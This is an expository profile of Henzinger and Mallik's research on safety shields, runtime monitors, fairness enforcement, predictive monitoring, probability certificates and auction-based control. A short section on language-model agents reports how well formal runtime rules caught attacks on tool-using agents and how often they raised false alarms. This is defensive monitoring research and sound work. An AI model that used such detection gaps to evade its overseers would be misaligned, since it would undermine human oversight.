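A classical safety shield blocks any action that could lead to harm, however unlikely. In many settings this would rule out almost every action, so engineers may prefer a rule that permits a small probability of harm. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can always enforce such a rule without sometimes interfering with a controller that already satisfies it.

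Their example has five states. In a version with a robot, the robot reaches one of two junctions with equal probability. Each junction has a safe route and a shortcut that always ends in a crash, and the rule permits a crash probability of at most 50%. A controller that takes the shortcut at only one junction satisfies the rule, but one that takes it at both always crashes. When the controller proposes the shortcut at one junction, the shield can't observe what the controller would have done at the other. A shield that permits both shortcuts is therefore unsafe, while one that blocks either shortcut interferes with a controller that takes only that shortcut and so satisfies the rule.

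Heck and colleagues offer several compromises. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the paths not taken. It is always safe, but in their experiments it permitted no more than a classical shield. An optimistic shield assumes the best and never blocks a safe controller, but it can let the total risk exceed the limit. A saturated shield permits as much as it can without becoming unsafe. For example, it might permit the shortcut at one junction but not the other. Designers can get close to a saturated shield by adding permitted actions from logs of past runs, though this may take a lot of data.

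The joint papers with Mallik use absolute rules, so the impossibility result doesn't apply to them. But for physical machines, an absolute guarantee needs a firm bound on what can go wrong. In the robot test, Corsi and colleagues allowed position errors of up to 0.01 units per step along each axis, a quarter of the distance the robot covers in one step at full speed.

Mallik's remark to IMDEA Software about mismatches between models and real machines is therefore a serious objection in practice. Engineers can allow for larger errors, but the elimination algorithm may then discard more states, leaving the robot less room to move. Another approach is to estimate the uncertainty from data. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces each transition probability with an interval and blocks actions whose worst-case risk exceeds a threshold. Its guarantee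 holds only with high probability, and the shield ignores risks already taken, so several permitted risks could add up to more than the threshold.

The fixed-horizon fairness shield largely escapes this objection, because it only counts its own decisions.

### Language-model agents

Language-model agents, which send emails or move money by calling software tools, may not have the precise specification and small model that a shield needs. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) points out that a program can enforce a daily cap on transfers exactly, but a ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients depends on a fallible judgement about what the email contains. Writing the rules is also hard. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that language models correctly translated only 25% to 34% of requirements into a formal planning language on one benchmark.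 Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, checked five general rules against recorded runs. The rules caught 70% of successful attacks but also flagged 29% of harmless runs, largely because the records didn't show which actions a user had approved. Shields therefore look practical for narrow rules about amounts and permissions, if the system records what those rules refer to.

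## How the work fits Henzinger's research on trustworthy AI

Thomas Henzinger co-wrote all of Mallik's fairness papers described so far. Henzinger has been a professor at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA) since 2009 and was its president until 2022. ISTA's page *Henzinger_Thomas Group* lists "Trustworthy AI" among the group's current projects, along with software monitoring and the design of autonomous agents. Much of this research began before Mallik arrived or has continued since Mallik left.

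### What Henzinger proposes

In an interview with Könighofer (2023), *From Static to Runtime Verification*, Henzinger said the main focus of the research had shifted from static to runtime verification over the past couple of years. Many people, including Henzinger, had wrongly seen runtime verification as a "poor man's version of verification". It appeals to Henzinger partly because a monitor can measure how badly a system is failing, as well as whether it fails.

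The European Research Council supports this work with a grant of about €2.45 million, which runs from January 2022 to December 2026 according to ISTA's *Vigilant algorithmic monitoring of software*. *When software supervises software*, an entry in the European Commission's CORDIS database of research projects, gives the project's objective. Henzinger, the principal investigator, proposes to pair each "decision maker", the program that does the work, with a "decision checker" that watches it in real time and warns or intervenes. Like the fairness monitors, the checkers would be independent of the software they watch.

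The objective describes monitoring as a "best-effort" activity that needs neither complete specifications nor perfect accuracy. The proofs in the joint papers are compatible with this because Henzinger wants a theory of how much precision a monitor loses when it has less time or memory, and a proved error interval is one way to state that precision.

*Vigilant Algorithmic Monitoring of Software*, the project's CORDIS progress report to December 2024, highlights three results: the work on fairness monitors with Mallik; software that connects monitors to running programs and drops some events when a monitor can't keep up; and a theory of properties with numerical values. In the classical theory, a finite observation can refute a safety property, such as "the robot never crashes", but not a liveness property, such as "the robot eventually recharges". Henzinger's project extended this distinction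 to numerical properties and proved that each one is the minimum of a safety part and a liveness part. Of the three results, only the fairness work appears in Mallik's publication lists.

Henzinger has also kept working on proof before deployment. In the abstract of a 2024 keynote at the formal methods conference ISoLA (*Keynote Speakers*), Henzinger advocates using neural networks both as controllers and as correctness certificates. A certificate is compact evidence that a system has some property. Training produces the controller and the certificate together, and a verifier checks that the certificate is valid. In another abstract, for the fiftieth anniversary of the theoretical computer science conference ICALP, Henzinger argues that this approach could provide formal guarantees for robots and autopilots. In *Certificates in AI* (2026), Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia call systems that produce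 verifiable certificates along with their results "certifiable machine learning".

The keynote credits joint work with Krishnendu Chatterjee, Mathias Lechner and Đorđe Žikelić, but not with Mallik. It also relies on a verifier checking neural networks over a whole region of states, which is the kind of verification whose limits Mallik emphasises in his papers. In his ICALP abstract, Henzinger promises only that learning the two together can make the remaining verification less complex.

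### From verified controllers to fairness

Mallik trained as an electrical and control engineer before doing a doctorate in computer science with Rupak Majumdar. On a web page from that time, Mallik describes the main topic as the automatic synthesis of provably correct controllers. The standard method divides a machine's possible states into a grid, as the robot shields do, but the grid quickly becomes too large as states include more numbers. With ten divisions along each axis, a state described by two numbers needs 100 cells, and one described by six needs a million. Mallik, Majumdar and others reduced the problem by using coarse grids where possible and fine ones only where necessary.

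Another of these joint projects, from 2019, concerned machines designed with little advance knowledge of the disturbances they will face. The machine starts with a preliminary controller and collects data, and the algorithm then updates only the affected parts of the model. Mallik was therefore working on inaccurate models several years before he named them as a priority for the group in Madrid.

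According to Mallik's *Curriculum Vitae* (2023), Mallik earned a doctorate in June 2022 and began a postdoc with Henzinger the next month. The CV lists no papers on fairness before 2023. Henzinger's grant came from a 2020 call and names fairness as something to monitor, so Henzinger probably had the topic in mind before Mallik arrived. The two then developed the monitors and fairness shields with several colleagues. Mallik had moved to IMDEA by the end of 2024.

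### Forecasting a violation

Two joint papers from the end of this period deal with machines instead of fairness. The first, *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems* (Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues, 2024), presents a monitor designed to warn of a violation before it happens. The monitor observes a machine's state at regular intervals but has no access to the controller or the equations of motion. It estimates the current trend from the last few states and extends it into the future as a polynomial curve.

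With three observations x₋₂, x₋₁ and x₀, taken τ seconds apart, the monitor estimates

speed v = (x₀ − x₋₁) / τ,

acceleration a = (x₀ − 2x₋₁ + x₋₂) / τ²,

and predicts that after s seconds the value will be x₀ + vs + as²/2.

Suppose a car is 2.00 m from a wall, then 1.90 m, then 1.78 m, at intervals of 0.1 seconds. The estimates are v = −1.2 m/s and a = −2 m/s², so the predicted distance after another 0.8 seconds is 0.18 m. Assuming constant speed gives 0.82 m. If the specification requires at least 0.5 m, only the forecast that includes acceleration produces a warning. The constant-speed method, known as time-to-collision, is common in autonomous driving and was the baseline in the paper's tests.

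Henzinger and colleagues prove a bound on the prediction error, which grows with the distance into the future and shrinks with more frequent sampling. The bound requires the machine's motion to be smooth, and calculating it requires limits on how sharply the motion can change, which a black-box observer doesn't know. ReLU networks also respond with sudden changes of slope, so the motion they produce may not be smooth enough for the theorem. The monitor still works in such cases, but its forecasts have no guarantee.

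The researchers tested the monitor on simulated racing cars at one-tenth scale. Some controllers followed a planned path, while others steered towards the largest gap. The table gives the share of dangerous moments at which each method failed to warn, and the share of safe moments at which it raised a false alarm. I calculated both shares from the paper's counts.

| Controllers and time ahead | Missed, new method | Missed, constant speed | False alarms, new method | False alarms, constant speed |
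|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned path, 0.5 s | 0.1% | 4.6% | 1.4% | 4.2% |
| Planned path, 1 s | 0.9% | 13.0% | 9.9% | 23.6% |
| Largest gap, 0.5 s | 0.7% | 19.2% | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Largest gap, 1 s | 0.3% | 8.9% | 26.2% | 19.8% |

The new method was better in every respect for cars that followed a path. For the gap-seeking cars, which moved less smoothly, it missed far fewer dangers but raised more false alarms. When predicting one second ahead, it gave a warning at more than a quarter of safe moments. A backup controller that took over at every warning would often do so unnecessarily.

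### Proving a probability in advance

The second paper belongs to static verification. In *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control*, Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues (2025) use a certificate to prove that a system affected by random noise meets a specification with at least a given probability. The certificate consists mainly of two functions that assign a number to each state. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value. The paper's safety function must satisfy a stricter condition, falling by at least a fixed amount on average at every step while the system stays in a safe region.

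The main example is a point that moves at random along a line. It starts between 2 and 3, and each step adds a number drawn uniformly from between −2 and 1, so the point moves down by 0.5 on average. If it ever passes 100, it stays where it is for ever. The specification requires the point to be at zero or below infinitely many times. The safety function is

V(x) = −9 + (5/16)x.

At the start, V is at most −8. It falls by 5/32 per step on average, and its possible changes in one step all lie within a range of width 1. By an earlier theorem, the probability that V ever reaches zero is then at most

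exp(−8 × 8 × (5/32) / 1²) = exp(−10) ≈ 0.00005.

V reaches zero at x = 28.8, so the point stays below 28.8 for ever, and never gets near 100, with probability above 0.9999.

The other function shows that the point keeps returning to zero or below. This function can't be negative, and it falls by at least 3/8 on average at each step while the point is above zero and within the safe region. This can't continue forever, so with probability 1 the point either reaches zero or below or leaves the region. The function may then rise by a limited amount, and the same argument applies from there.

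The paper's method covers all ω-regular specifications, a large class that includes combinations of "always", "eventually" and "infinitely often". Earlier supermartingale certificates either handled this class only when the required probability was 1, or allowed lower probabilities only for simpler specifications. The algorithm writes the certificate's functions as polynomials with unknown coefficients and uses a solver to find values that satisfy all the conditions. It can also leave the controller's coefficients unknown and produce a controller together with its proof, which is correct-by-construction synthesis, the subject of Mallik's doctorate.

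The tool solved eleven problems with a probability bound of 0.9999 each, taking between 0.35 and 172 seconds per problem on a laptop. All of them involved this random walk or a version with a controller, so they give little evidence of how the method would perform on a machine whose state has many dimensions. The algorithm also needs polynomial equations for the system and its controller, which rules out a typical neural controller, and information about the distribution of the noise. Some systems meet their specifications even though no certificate of this kind exists, so a failed search doesn't show that a system violates its specification.

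The subject draws on both researchers' earlier work. In 2020 Mallik, Majumdar and Sadegh Soudjani published a grid-based method for making a noisy system visit a set of states infinitely often. Henzinger recommends supermartingales as certificates for noisy systems in his keynote. Žikelić, one of the collaborators named in the keynote, also co-authored both papers described here.

### Fairness research without Mallik

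Henzinger's group has continued the work on fairness. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, put monitors and shields into one framework by reducing decisions to coin tosses. The paper surveys the earlier results, including those with Mallik, and adds some new ones. It distinguishes three quantities that a regulator might care about: the average of the actual outcomes, the average bias of the coins so far, and the bias of the current coin.

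The framework also shows why monitors need assumptions. Suppose a bank refuses every applicant at first and may later switch to accepting everyone, but outsiders don't know when or whether it will. After any number of refusals, the long-run acceptance rate could still be 0 or 1, so a monitor that must be right in every case can only report the whole range between them.

Enforcing an average needs much weaker assumptions. To keep the acceptance rate near 50%, a shield can accept the next applicant whenever the rate so far is at or below 50%, and refuse otherwise. After t decisions the rate is within 1/t of the target, however the bank behaves. This shield ignores the classifier, so it would be useless in a real bank. The hard part of designing a shield is getting a similar guarantee with few overrides, which both the joint fairness shields and the later energy shields attempt.

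Konstantin Kueffner, a co-author of nearly all the fairness papers, finished a doctoral thesis on monitoring algorithmic fairness at ISTA in 2026. Mallik's CV lists Kueffner among the doctoral students Mallik mentored there.

### Wrong models and competing goals

Mallik's own plans focus on physical systems. The IMDEA Software Institute's *IMDEA Software Researcher Kaushik Mallik Receives Ramón y Cajal Fellowship* (2025) announced five years of support from the Spanish science ministry for research on self-driving cars, power grids and similar systems. The fellowship will help him build a research group. The project aims to make uncertainty about the model central to the design process, taking up the problem he had described to IMDEA Software a year earlier. The announcement doesn't explain how the new methods would work.

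In a second line of research, Mallik studies how to combine components that pursue different goals. The publications page at ISTA includes *Auction-Based Scheduling* (2024), by Guy Avni, Mallik and Suman Sadhukhan. *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (Shabadi and Mallik, 2026) applies auctions to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Its example is a robot that feeds cats in a shelter. Each request for food gets its own policy, a rule for choosing actions, and the policies bid for control of the robot. The highest bidder controls it for a fixed number of steps. When a request appears or disappears, the system adds or removes one policy without retraining.

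A policy could win every auction by bidding high, so bids carry a penalty. In one version, only the winner is penalized, by its bid multiplied by a constant ρ. Suppose ρ = 0.1 and the maximum bid is 200. Winning the next round is worth 10 points to the first policy and 6 to the second. A winning bid of 60 would cancel the second policy's gain, and anything higher would leave it with a net loss. The first policy can win with a bid of 61, lose 6.1 points to the penalty and still gain 3.9.

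Shabadi and Mallik prove a general version of this result. If the maximum penalty exceeds every policy's gain from winning, and the largest gain exceeds the next by more than ρ, the policy with the largest gain wins in every pure Nash equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no policy randomises its bid and none could do better by changing its bid alone. The theorem doesn't show that training will reach an equilibrium. The evidence for that is experimental, as is the evidence for the claim that the method beats a single policy trained on all the goals.

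The theorem also doesn't guarantee the best total result, and the authors call the solution greedy. Suppose one cat is to the right, and winning is worth 10 points to its policy. Two cats are to the left, and going left is worth 6 points to each of their policies. The robot goes right, although going left would add 12 points in total. The guarantee also differs in kind from a shield's, because it determines which goal gets priority and doesn't rule out any dangerous action.

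### Shared and separate work

The joint papers list names alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who contributed what. The fairness monitors, the fairness shields, the forecasting method and the probability certificates are therefore best credited to all their authors. Each researcher's interests are clearer from their separate publications. Henzinger has worked with other colleagues on the general theory of monitoring and on using neural networks as certificates. Mallik worked on verified controllers and uncertain disturbances before joining the group and has returned to those subjects in Madrid.

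The work on auctions is harder to attribute to either Henzinger or Mallik alone. Henzinger told Könighofer he had long been interested in games as a tool for verification and synthesis, and he co-authored *Bidding Games with Charging* (2024) with Mallik. The two published another paper on bidding games with three colleagues in 2026, more than a year after Mallik moved to IMDEA.
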